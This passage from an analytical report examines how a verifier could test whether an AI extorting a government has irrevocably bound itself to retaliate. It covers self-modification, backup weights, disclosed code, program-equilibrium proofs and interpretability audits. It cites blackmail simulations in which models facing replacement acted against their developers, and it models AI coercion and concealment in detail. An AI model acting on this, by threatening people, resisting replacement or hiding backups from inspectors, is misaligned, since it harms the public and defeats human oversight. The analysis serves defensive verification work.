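*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites the program around its language model, including its editing tools and the way it works through a task, but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in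 practice, so their system tests each new version instead. A government should not expect proof of what a change will do if the AI cannot prove it even to itself.

The improved program also worked with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the problems, while the original program solved 19% with the same model. The improvements carried over because they were in the code. A goal in the weights would be lost when the model was replaced, and an AI that says it has "rewritten itself" could mean that it changed either its code or its weights.

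The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. A system that can do this could in principle remove a rule against further changes that it had imposed on itself.

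All of these systems pursue higher scores on tasks, and a higher score is not evidence of a new goal. The closest evidence about installing a disposition comes from humans training models, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Even they had to test the models afterwards to measure how far the disposition had shifted.

### Whether the change would stay narrow

A threat works best if the AI would attack after a refusal and at no other time, but training may not be that precise. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues described the effect in models they had trained on insecure code, among other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test in which fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned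 answers to other questions from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning led to much worse answers on some questions than on others, and that the model's internal activity beforehand partly predicted which ones. They also varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning, looking for a version that learned the narrow lesson equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

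If the effects of training for retaliation spread in the same way, they would raise both q, the chance of retaliation after a refusal, and r, the chance of harm after a concession. Suppose a clean change would give q = 0.7 and r = 0.1. The difference is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.2 from the earlier example, so the government should concede. If careless training had pushed r up to 0.55, the difference would be 0.15 and the government should refuse, even though the AI really had changed itself. Nobody knows whether the effects of training on examples of targeted retaliation would spread as far as those of training on risky financial data did. A verifier should test the changed model on matters unrelated to the threat and compare it with the original model, if the AI can produce it.

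A narrow change might also be shallow. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of this, though it tested beliefs rather than goals. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, usually in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a made-up recent news event, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods: telling the model the fact in its instructions, editing selected weights directly, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

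They then challenged the beliefs by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the belief for four turns. Beliefs that came only from instructions often collapsed, and direct editing did poorly throughout. Most beliefs implanted with documents held up, and the models sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In a further test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference, although the researchers tested only up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments).

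The absurd facts were weaker. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. An AI with a badly fitting new goal might similarly pass every test of whether it would retaliate, then abandon the plan when something prompted it to review its reasons. This is only an analogy, because Slocum and colleagues say they tested isolated facts, not values. The method also does not always work at scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to mislead models about dangerous biology with invented documents, but often improved the models' scores on the subject.

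The verifier can also draw on the study of beliefs to check whether the AI holds false beliefs about retaliation. An AI that falsely believed retaliation had no downside might retaliate even if its goals had not changed, and tests for new desires alone would miss this.

### The AI's own alignment problem

An AI might foresee these difficulties and leave its weights alone. The law professor Peter Salib makes this argument about self-improvement in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He starts from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intended. He argues that an AI faces the same problem when it trains a more capable successor or retrains itself into one.

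An AI that trains its successor with the same scoring rule its human developers used on it could still end up with a successor that has different goals, because training can produce goals that only correlate with the score. Salib gives the example of a program trained to open chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When it was moved to a world with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The original AI's own goals probably differ from its scoring rule too, and it cannot simply copy them into the new system because they are spread across billions of weights that it cannot read. Salib concludes that an AI able to understand this danger would put off improving itself until it had solved alignment. He expects most AIs to understand the danger before they can improve themselves, since ordinary people already can.

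Salib is writing about gains in capability. An AI that only wants to bind itself need not create anything stronger than itself, which removes much of the danger he describes. But unlike an AI seeking more capability, it must change one of its goals and leave the rest alone, without being able to read any of them.

The earlier arithmetic can include this risk. In the running example, binding was worth 30p − 10 to the AI, where p is the chance that the government concedes. Let m be the chance that the retraining goes wrong, and D the resulting loss as judged by the AI's present goals. If bluffing never works, binding is worthwhile only when

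30p − 10 > m × D

With p at 0.8, the left side is 14. If the AI would lose 200 from a botched change, binding stops being worthwhile once m exceeds 7%. An AI that took emergent misalignment seriously might well estimate m to be higher and prefer an external device, or no threat at all.

Salib grants that an AI that had solved alignment could change itself safely. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs will eventually be able to change themselves freely, perhaps by learning to understand and edit their own weights or by designing an AI that is easier to understand. A verifier could test an AI's claim to have this ability by asking it to predict exactly how a harmless edit to a test model would change that model's behaviour.

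A better reply for this case is that the AI doesn't need to understand its weights. It could train many changed copies, test them, discard the failures and switch over only when it was satisfied. SEAL did this on a small scale in its puzzle-solving experiments, where it generated 15 candidate changes for each training task and learned only from those that led to a correct answer. Such trial and error could reduce m considerably, though only for failures that the tests can detect. Some AIs also have little to lose, such as the models in the blackmail simulations, which learned that the company was about to replace them. If such an AI would lose only 20 from a botched change, it could accept a 70% chance of failure.

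This reply is strong enough that a verifier should not dismiss a changed-goal claim on Salib's argument alone. The argument still counts against a claim from a cautious AI that has a lot to lose and no good way to test changes. It also suggests that a verifier should check whether the AI has kept its old weights. A careful AI would want to keep them in case the change went wrong, and it could then use them to undo the commitment.

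### How much retraining a goal could withstand

Even if the AI really has acquired the goal, further training might remove it. Researchers have studied this possibility mainly in connection with safety. Before 2025, they had shown that a little fine-tuning could remove a model's trained refusals, sometimes with data that contained nothing harmful. Developers responded with tamper-resistant models, trained so that later fine-tuning is meant to either fail to restore the unwanted behaviour or ruin the model.

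The inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models against nine kinds of tampering, the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if an attacker keeps training a defended model. The team applied six defences to four models with public weights, then fine-tuned each model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment, for a total of 72 runs. Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models' harmfulness scores ended within 0.013 of the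 undefended model's. However, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness low on the model Zephyr throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the order of moves. The defender has to settle on a defence before releasing the model, and the attacker can then choose how long to train. An AI that binds itself is in the defender's position. Once it has installed the goal, anyone who wants to remove that goal can train the AI for longer than it allowed for.

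Leaving material out of training has produced the most durable result. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated web text.

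Filtering training data would not help an AI make a goal permanent. It cannot filter the data it was already trained on, so it would have to train a successor from scratch. More importantly, a disposition to retaliate is a propensity, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests.

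Even the strongest result is modest in absolute terms. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and the researchers say that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They think an attacker's main obstacle is getting good data, because expert material on dangerous biology is expensive. But someone trying to remove a tendency to retaliate would need only examples of an agent backing down, which a language model can write by itself.

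These experiments measured refusals and knowledge, and none tried to remove a goal that an AI had chosen. Such a goal might be harder to remove if it were tied to everything else the model valued. Still, the results don't support the claim that ordinary fine-tuning can make a disposition permanent.

A commitment could also disappear by accident. As SEAL made one change after another to itself, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. An AI that continued to learn after binding itself might slowly lose its disposition to retaliate. A verifier should find out whether the copy that controls the means of harm is still learning.

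### Why a durable goal may still not bind

Even if no amount of retraining could remove the new goal, the AI could still back down if something could put a surviving copy of its old weights back in charge, or if it could train a replacement from another starting point. Whether the AI is bound therefore depends on everything that could replace its current weights, as well as on how durable the goal is within them.

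The changed copy might never try to restore its old goals. Salib has pointed out that a successor with different goals would try to preserve them, as the goal-preservation argument implies. But a second copy that never received the change, a program that reloads old weights on a schedule, or a human accomplice might restore the older version.

Old versions tend to survive because keeping them is good engineering practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine stores every version that can still edit code, and its designers describe this archive as a safeguard because it lets them return to an earlier version. Once weights have left the machine that produced them, nobody can be sure of recalling every copy. The International AI Safety Report makes this point about publicly released models, in a passage O'Brien and colleagues quote.

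In many cases the AI wouldn't need a backup to undo the rewrite. SEAL and the study of implanted beliefs both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. Deleting the extra numbers restores the original model. A developer can merge them into the weights, but anyone who kept a copy can subtract them again and recover the original, apart from rounding errors. A verifier who receives only the merged file cannot tell from it whether such a copy still exists.

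Someone could also suppress a disposition without changing any weights. In the test with risky financial data, the researchers extracted a pattern of internal activity from the original model and used it to steer the fine-tuned one as it ran, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The program around an AI could apply such a correction after a refusal, so a verifier should check the program for one. A surviving older copy of the AI would be useful here too, as the source of the pattern.

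Suppose, for example, that the verifier is 90% confident that the change is real and 90% confident that the disclosed copy is the one that would act. The verifier also sees a 95% chance that the goal would withstand retraining, but only a 30% chance that no route leads back to an older version. If these are independent, the product is about 0.23, just over the threshold of 0.2. Perfect resistance to retraining would raise it only to 0.24, while raising the 30% to 60% would bring it to 0.46.

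This estimate of q is on the low side because it assumes that the AI would use any available way to reverse the change. The changed copy might retaliate before anything replaced it, or the AI might keep a backup and never use it, so a backup doesn't prove that the AI is bluffing. If the threat is catastrophic, the backup may not affect the government's decision. For example, if the government would lose 1,000 from retaliation and the threshold is 0.02, an estimate of 0.23 is far above the threshold, and the government would need another reason to refuse.

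### What evidence a verifier could ask for

To show that a change is irrevocable, the AI can give the verifier some evidence to examine, but it must also show that something does not exist.

| Evidence | What it could establish | Does it require proof that something does not exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights | That a training run could have produced the change | No |
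| A repeat of the training by the verifier, starting from the old weights | That the data lead to a model that behaves like the disclosed one | No |
| Tests before and after the change, including on unrelated subjects | How narrow the change is | No |
| Attempts by the verifier to train the goal out of a copy | How much retraining of the kinds tried the goal withstands | Partly: no test can rule out a better method |
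| Removal of the AI's permission to alter the acting copy | That the AI cannot retrain it through the controls inspected | Partly: there must be no other way in |
| Destruction of the old weights and of any separate file that holds the change | That those particular files no longer exist | Yes: there must be no other copy anywhere |
| An inventory of the computers the AI can use | What training it could do on those machines | Yes: there must be no undeclared computing power |
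| A list of successors, accomplices and scheduled programs | Which of them could restore an older version | Yes: the list must leave nothing out |

The verifier should not rely on the training records alone. In the laboratory simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the logs looked normal even though the training had not made the intended change. Repeating the run would be a better check, but it requires the old weights, which the AI is supposed to destroy. The AI could instead give the old weights to the verifier and then delete its own copy. The verifier could then compare the two models, if it kept the old one where the AI could not reach it.

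That still would not show that the AI had kept no other copy. An AI with a hidden backup could produce the same deletion record, so the record should hardly change the verifier's estimate of whether a backup exists. An independent party could provide better evidence by storing the acting copy where the AI could not alter it and holding the only key to the means of harm. The verifier could inspect that arrangement directly instead of searching the world for backups. But whoever held the key could also prevent the attack, and it is hard to see why an independent party would agree to help an extortionist make its threat credible.

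## What disclosed source code can and cannot prove

An AI that cannot find a third party to hold the key has to persuade the government with what it can show, most obviously its own program files. The theory behind this idea comes from a branch of game theory in which the players are computer programs that read each other before they act. Disclosed code can make a threat credible in that setting, but a government can learn much less from the code of a neural network.

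### Programs that read each other

The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 0, although both would have preferred 2.

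In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program reads the other's text and then makes a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Later researchers call Tennenholtz's example CliqueBot:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
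    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one of them submits a different program in the hope of getting 3, the texts no longer match, so the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

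A CliqueBot is a program that cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this a fairly trivial way to get cooperation and cite earlier researchers who thought it too fragile for practical use. An extra space in one program is enough to make two CliqueBots defect against each other. Two copies of the same AI could cooperate by checking that their weights files match, even if neither could interpret a single number in them. A government has nothing of its own to compare with the AI's files, so it would have to work out what they do.

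### Cooperation through proof

A sturdier program is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every proof of up to k characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The other program can have any source code. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit DUPOC, because it never cooperates with a program that will defect.

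The limit k on proof length can change what a program does. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror-image program CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if its limit is 10 characters, because no proof is that short, but it finds the proof and defects if its limit is a billion characters.

Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

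The explanation is a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove P itself. The condition looks trivial, since one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove this about any statement. But it can do so only for the statements it can prove anyway. Now let P be "both DUPOCs cooperate":

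1. Suppose that a short proof of P exists.
2. Each program searches all short proofs, so each finds this one.
3. A DUPOC that finds a proof of the other's cooperation cooperates, so P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the text of the programs. They therefore amount to a proof that if P has a short proof, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. If k is large enough for it to fit, both programs find it and cooperate.

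This avoids an endless chain of programs reasoning about each other because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, in this case roughly "if the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate". If the programs verified it, they could also verify that they had done so, and from these two facts they could prove that they cooperate. Having proved that, they would cooperate, so the sentence is true. This argument is a proof of the sentence, and the programs can find it.

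Bárász and co-authors obtained cooperation of this kind in 2014 for idealised programs with unlimited time, and Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer-checked version of the theory in about 159,000 lines of formal proof, mostly written by language models. These results don't require running the programs, which would be impractical. The proofs show that a large enough k exists but don't calculate it.

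Critch and colleagues defined a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. They said that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and they labelled the example easy. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough k, it defects against every program. If it finds the proof, it defects, which makes any statement that begins "if I cooperate" trivially true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Specialists misjudged a program only a few lines long when they could read all of it, so a government should be careful about trusting an expert's reading of a much longer one.

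### A threat written as a program

The same machinery can support threats. In the running example, an AI could hand the decision to a program like this:

```
def respond(government_move):
    if government_move == "concede":
        return "hold back"
    else:
        return "retaliate"
```

A reader can quickly prove that the input "refuse" fails the program's test and makes it return "retaliate", while "concede" makes it return "hold back". So q, the chance of retaliation after a refusal, is 1, and r, the chance of harm after a concession, is 0. The difference is 1, far above the threshold of 0.2, so the government should concede if this program really controls the attack.

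The proof does not need Löb's theorem because the program responds to what the government does without predicting it. A program modelled on DUPOC would retaliate unless it could prove that the government was going to concede. A human government has no source code to analyse, so the search for a proof would fail and the program would retaliate even against a government that was about to concede. Both q and r would be 1, so conceding would gain the government nothing.

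The program that Duclaux and colleagues corrected would fail in a similar way. Used as a threat, it would retaliate if it could prove that holding back would imply a refusal. By the same argument, it would attack even a government that conceded. A verifier should therefore ask for proof both that the program retaliates after a refusal and that it holds back after a concession.

This game has another equilibrium besides the one in which the AI submits the threat program. If the AI's program always holds back and the government's always refuses, both get 0. The AI would lose 10 by switching to the threat program, and the government would lose 20 by switching to concession, so neither has a reason to change.

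A general result called the commitment folk theorem covers such cases. Adam Kalai and three co-authors published a version in 2010, with commitments such as legal contracts between human institutions in mind. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself.

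Suppose an attack after a concession would leave the government at −120 and the AI at +10. If the AI is determined to attack, the government's best option is to refuse and lose 100. The AI can guarantee itself 0 by holding back. The theorem therefore allows any achievable outcome that gives the government at least −100 and the AI at least 0.

This range includes the outcome without a threat and the one in which extortion succeeds. It also includes one in which the government concedes and the AI still attacks three times out of four. The government then loses 95 on average, slightly less than the 100 it would lose by refusing, and the AI gains 12.5. To hold the AI to this arrangement, the government's program would have to refuse to concede if the AI submitted any other program. The theorem shows which outcomes are possible once the players can read each other's programs, but it does not predict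 which one they will reach.

### When programs see only part of each other

Full disclosure is rare, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency. In their model, a program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's source code. It cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability that reaches a threshold, called its caution level. For example, a program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperates if that total is 0.85. It can still be exploited, because its opponent may be one of the other candidates.

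They prove that partial information can be worthless. If each player can make its program act differently without changing anything the other sees, the pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game without disclosure. In their example, one player sees only how the other's program responds to a set of test inputs, and so cannot deter it from behaving differently on other inputs. Similarly, if an AI could replace a retaliating program with a bluffing one without changing the disclosed material, the disclosure should not change q.

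They then ran experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier and eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. With full transparency, both players always cooperated in some equilibria and always defected in others. In the only other equilibrium, the players chose among three programs at random, both cooperated 11 times out of 18, and each earned 1.5 on average. The researchers also simulated 1,000 populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one.

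Partial transparency here is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the information removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium when the information reflected how similarly the candidate programs behave.

| Caution level | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
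| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

The shift from defection to cooperation was abrupt. At a caution level of 0.8, defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Cooperation required less information when that information reflected similarities in the programs' text. At a caution level of 0.5, this lowered the threshold from 0.14 to 0.07.

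Some of these results depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation when transparency was full, and cooperation under partial transparency no longer had a single threshold.

The experiments measured cooperation between programs and did not involve threats against people, so 0.48 shouldn't be read as the amount of disclosure that makes a threat credible. Duclaux and colleagues were interested in collusion, where AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate instead. The programs also chose among eight known candidates, and a government has no such list. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to connect their toy programs to large neural networks.

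The greater the threatened harm, the less certain a government needs to be that the threat is real before it concedes. If partial disclosure works at all, an AI may therefore need to disclose less of its code to win concessions with a catastrophic threat than with a moderate one.

### A government cannot submit a program

Two DUPOCs cooperate because each can read the other's code. A government has laws and published procedures, but officials interpret them and can change them, and nobody can derive its next decision from them. In the closest equivalent, Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions inspecting each other's policies, culture and staff, then signing a joint statement that both will cooperate. This would work only if each institution already had a firm habit of cooperating once it knew the other would. Critch and colleagues also warn that institutions could turn hostile as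 they become more transparent if they get along mainly because they do not understand each other, just as two CUPODs defect against each other.

Only the side making a threat needs to be transparent. The threat program above works without any knowledge of how the government makes decisions, as long as the government can read the program and the program can detect a concession. Because the government has no program of its own to disclose, the field's most attractive results, on mutual cooperation, don't apply, but the results on coercion still do.

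That lack gives the government some protection, because the AI has to guess how the government will respond. If bluffing never works, binding is worthwhile for the AI only when the chance of a concession is above one third. But a government that firmly intended to refuse would benefit if the AI could read that intention before binding itself, because the AI would then have no reason to do it.

### Where proofs about the code stop

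The source code of an AI built on a neural network looks nothing like the threat program. Reduced to its essentials, it might be:

```
weights = load("model_weights")
repeat:
    message = read_next_message()
    action = run_network(weights, message)
    carry_out(action)
```

A reader can prove that this program carries out whatever action the network returns. With the full code, the reader could also check whether a separate rule ever overrides the network. But the same code would run a model that would retaliate and a harmless one, because the difference is in the weights.

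Lin and colleagues describe the same obstacle for AIs that try to read each other. The weights have no obvious structure, and different weights can produce the same behaviour. They therefore had language models write strategies as ordinary programs that other language models could read and respond to. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid-world task where agents gather food together. But a language model reading code makes an informed guess about what the code does, and Lin and colleagues call their models approximate interpreters.

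An AI could move the decision to retaliate out of its neural network and into a short program. A verifier could then prove what the program does, but the AI would now be claiming that it had set up an automatic trigger, and the verifier would have to check whether anything could switch that trigger off.

There is also a general limit on what anyone can prove about programs. Rice's theorem implies that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as retaliate. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, so it does not show that verifying an AI is impossible. The threat program takes two lines to verify, and engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification.

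The practical obstacle to verifying a neural network is the number of possible inputs. If the network's weights are fixed and its input length is limited, that number is finite, so a verifier could in principle try every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible inputs of just 100 tokens, far too many for any computer to try. A proof would have to cover enormous numbers of inputs at once, and nobody knows how to write one for a statement like "this model retaliates whenever a government refuses".

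Escape clauses also make even short programs harder to verify. Suppose a program retaliates unless it can find a proof of at most k characters that gives it a reason to back down. To show that it will retaliate, the verifier has to prove that this search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that no general rule can guarantee such a proof within the same k characters, because the guarantee would lead to a contradiction. The verifier may therefore need a longer proof than the program can use. An AI that keeps thinking after a refusal is much less orderly than such a program, so proving that it will never find a reason to back down is likely to be harder still.

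### What disclosure costs the AI

The AI could also disclose its weights. The verifier could then run the model, show it a refusal and see what it does, which may well expose a bluff. The blackmail simulations never tested how the models responded to a refusal.

A network's outputs are usually partly random, so the verifier would need many runs. If the model retaliated in 300 of 1,000 simulated refusals, that would suggest a q of about 0.3, enough to favour conceding when the threshold is 0.2 and r is close to zero. A catastrophic threat requires more testing because the threshold is lower. When the government would lose 1,000, the threshold is about 0.02, and the true rate of retaliation could still be that high even if 150 simulated refusals produced none. These estimates are reliable only if the model behaves in a simulation as it would in reality. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other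 Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents become more capable.

The verifier can also look for conditions under which the model would back down. It could vary the wording of the refusal, add a counter-offer or a warning, or present the philosophers' arguments against carrying out failed threats. Suppose the model retaliates in 90% of runs after a plain refusal, but in only 5% after one particular reply. The government can then send that reply, and q falls from 0.9 to 0.05. With disclosure, the AI's commitment therefore has to withstand every reply the government can find by testing, rather than only the one it happens to send. The same tests might reveal the terms on which the AI would settle, if its commitment includes the kind of renegotiation conditions DiGiovanni describes.

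Disclosure could also help the government defend itself. The files might contain passwords or show which systems the AI can reach, and test runs might reveal how it would attack. Suppose that before disclosure the government sees a 20% chance that the AI is bound and a 90% chance that its attack would succeed, so q, the product of the two, is 0.18. After studying the files, the government is 90% sure that the AI is bound, but it has fixed so many weaknesses that an attack would have only a 20% chance of success. q is still 0.18, just under the threshold, so the AI has gained nothing by revealing its secrets.

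Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which a loss of privacy hurts both sides. Two people could earn 100 each from a joint business, and one of them would protect the profits with a four-letter password. Normally the other partner would not try to guess it, because a wrong guess means prison. But if that partner can easily simulate the first person's choice of password, the partner can steal the money. The first person foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. An AI and a government might similarly fail to reach a settlement if the AI could prove its good faith only by revealing how to disable it.

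Because of these risks, a bound AI might keep its weights secret, so secrecy doesn't prove that an AI is bluffing. Suppose half of all AIs that make threats are bound, 60% of those disclose their weights, and bluffers never do. Of the AIs that keep their weights secret, about 29% are bound, which is still above the 20% threshold. An AI that discloses its source code but not its weights takes much less risk, but the government also learns much less about what the AI would do.

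### When inspection helps and when it hurts

Kovařík and colleagues mainly study a game in which one player can pay to simulate the other before choosing a move. In their leading example, Alice is thinking of letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it is not, the company takes $150,000, including all her savings. If she can't simulate the AI, she expects to be cheated and walks away.

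Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. In the better equilibrium, she simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. The company cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000, so both do better than if she had walked away. If simulation became slightly cheaper, Alice would use it just as often, and the company would cheat less.

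A government's doubts about what the AI will do after a concession resemble Alice's problem. Suppose the AI really is bound, with q at 0.9, and would almost always keep its word after a concession, but the government puts r, the chance that it would break its word, at 0.8. The government refuses and loses 90 on average. If testing showed that r was only 0.05, the government would concede, and its expected loss would fall to 25. The AI would also do better, gaining about 20 instead of losing 9.

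Being able to check whether the AI is bound at all can have the opposite effect. Suppose the government can concede, refuse, or inspect the AI before deciding whether to concede or refuse, and that inspecting lowers its payoff by 2. In the table, the government's payoff comes first, and r is zero.

| Government's choice | AI has bound itself | AI is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | −20, +20 | −20, +20 |
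| Refuse | −100, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Inspect, then choose | −22, +20 | −2, 0 |

If the government refuses without inspecting and the AI bluffs, neither has a reason to change, and both get 0. In another equilibrium, the AI binds itself 2.5% of the time, and the government inspects one time in three and refuses without inspecting the rest of the time. The AI still averages 0, but the government loses 2.5 on average.

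The government does worse if it profits from inspecting, for instance because the AI pays the cost and adds a small reward. The government then always inspects. An AI that binds itself gains 20 and one that bluffs gets nothing, so the AI binds itself and the government loses 20. If inspection is free, the government can still end up making no concession, but only while it is certain that the AI is bluffing. If it has even a slight doubt, it does better to inspect than to refuse without inspecting.

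Kovařík and colleagues found the same pattern in a small abstract game, where the player who can simulate gets a payoff of 2 without simulation but only 1 if someone subsidises it. But they also show that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, being able to simulate never hurts the player who can do it. Once a threat has failed and the two sides are fighting over whether an attack succeeds, their conflict is close to zero-sum, so a government that has the AI's weights should be glad to have them. But before the AI has decided whether to bind itself, making it easy to inspect can encourage it to do so.

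These results assume that the player who simulates always makes the best reply to what it learns. A government could instead adopt a law against conceding, whatever an inspection shows. If the AI knew about this law before making its decision and believed that the government would obey it, the AI would expect to lose 10 by binding itself and nothing by bluffing, so it would not bind itself. But against a bound AI, the government would lose 100 by refusing and only 20 by conceding, so it would also have trouble making its commitment credible.

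## Looking for the commitment in the model's weights

A verifier who has the weights can stage a refusal and watch what the model does, but this doesn't show why the model does it. A model might retaliate in the test because it values retaliation, because it reasons that it should carry out its threats, or because it recognizes that the refusal is staged and that retaliating won't harm it. A model with only the last reason would probably back down after a real refusal. The verifier may be able to tell these cases apart by examining the network's internal activity.

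The verifier is looking for a conditional disposition, in this case a tendency to retaliate after a refusal that hasn't happened yet. A model's weights stay the same while it runs, but its internal activity depends on what it is reading, so a disposition to retaliate may leave no trace in that activity while the model summarises a report or answers a question about cooking. Evidence of general hostility would not be enough, because the model also has to hold back after a concession.

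### Ways of examining a network

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Researchers use interpretability methods to try to work out what those numbers represent and how they lead to the model's behaviour. A verifier would combine these methods with ordinary behavioural tests.

| Method | How it works | What it could show about the threat | Main weakness |
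|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | The verifier stages many situations and records the model's actions | How often the model retaliates after a refusal and holds back after a concession | The model may recognise the staging |
| Probing | A simple classifier learns to recognise one concept, such as deception, in the activations | Whether that concept is present when the model reads a refusal | The model may represent a concept without using it |
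| Circuit tracing | The verifier follows which internal features led to a particular output | Whether one act of retaliation came from a goal or from recognising a test | It explains one response at a time |
| Intervention | The verifier removes, adds or swaps a concept in the activations and watches for a change in behaviour | Whether retaliation depends on that concept | The change may disturb other things too |
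| Comparison of versions | The verifier compares activations before and after the claimed change | What the retraining was about | It requires the genuine old weights |
| AI auditing | Another AI chooses and runs the tests | Any of the above, on a larger scale | The auditor may miss or misreport evidence |

Comparing versions of the model suits this case well because the AI claims to have changed itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that relied only on questioning the model. A similar comparison might confirm that an AI's retraining was about retaliation, but not that the AI would now retaliate.

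### How well auditors find planted behaviours

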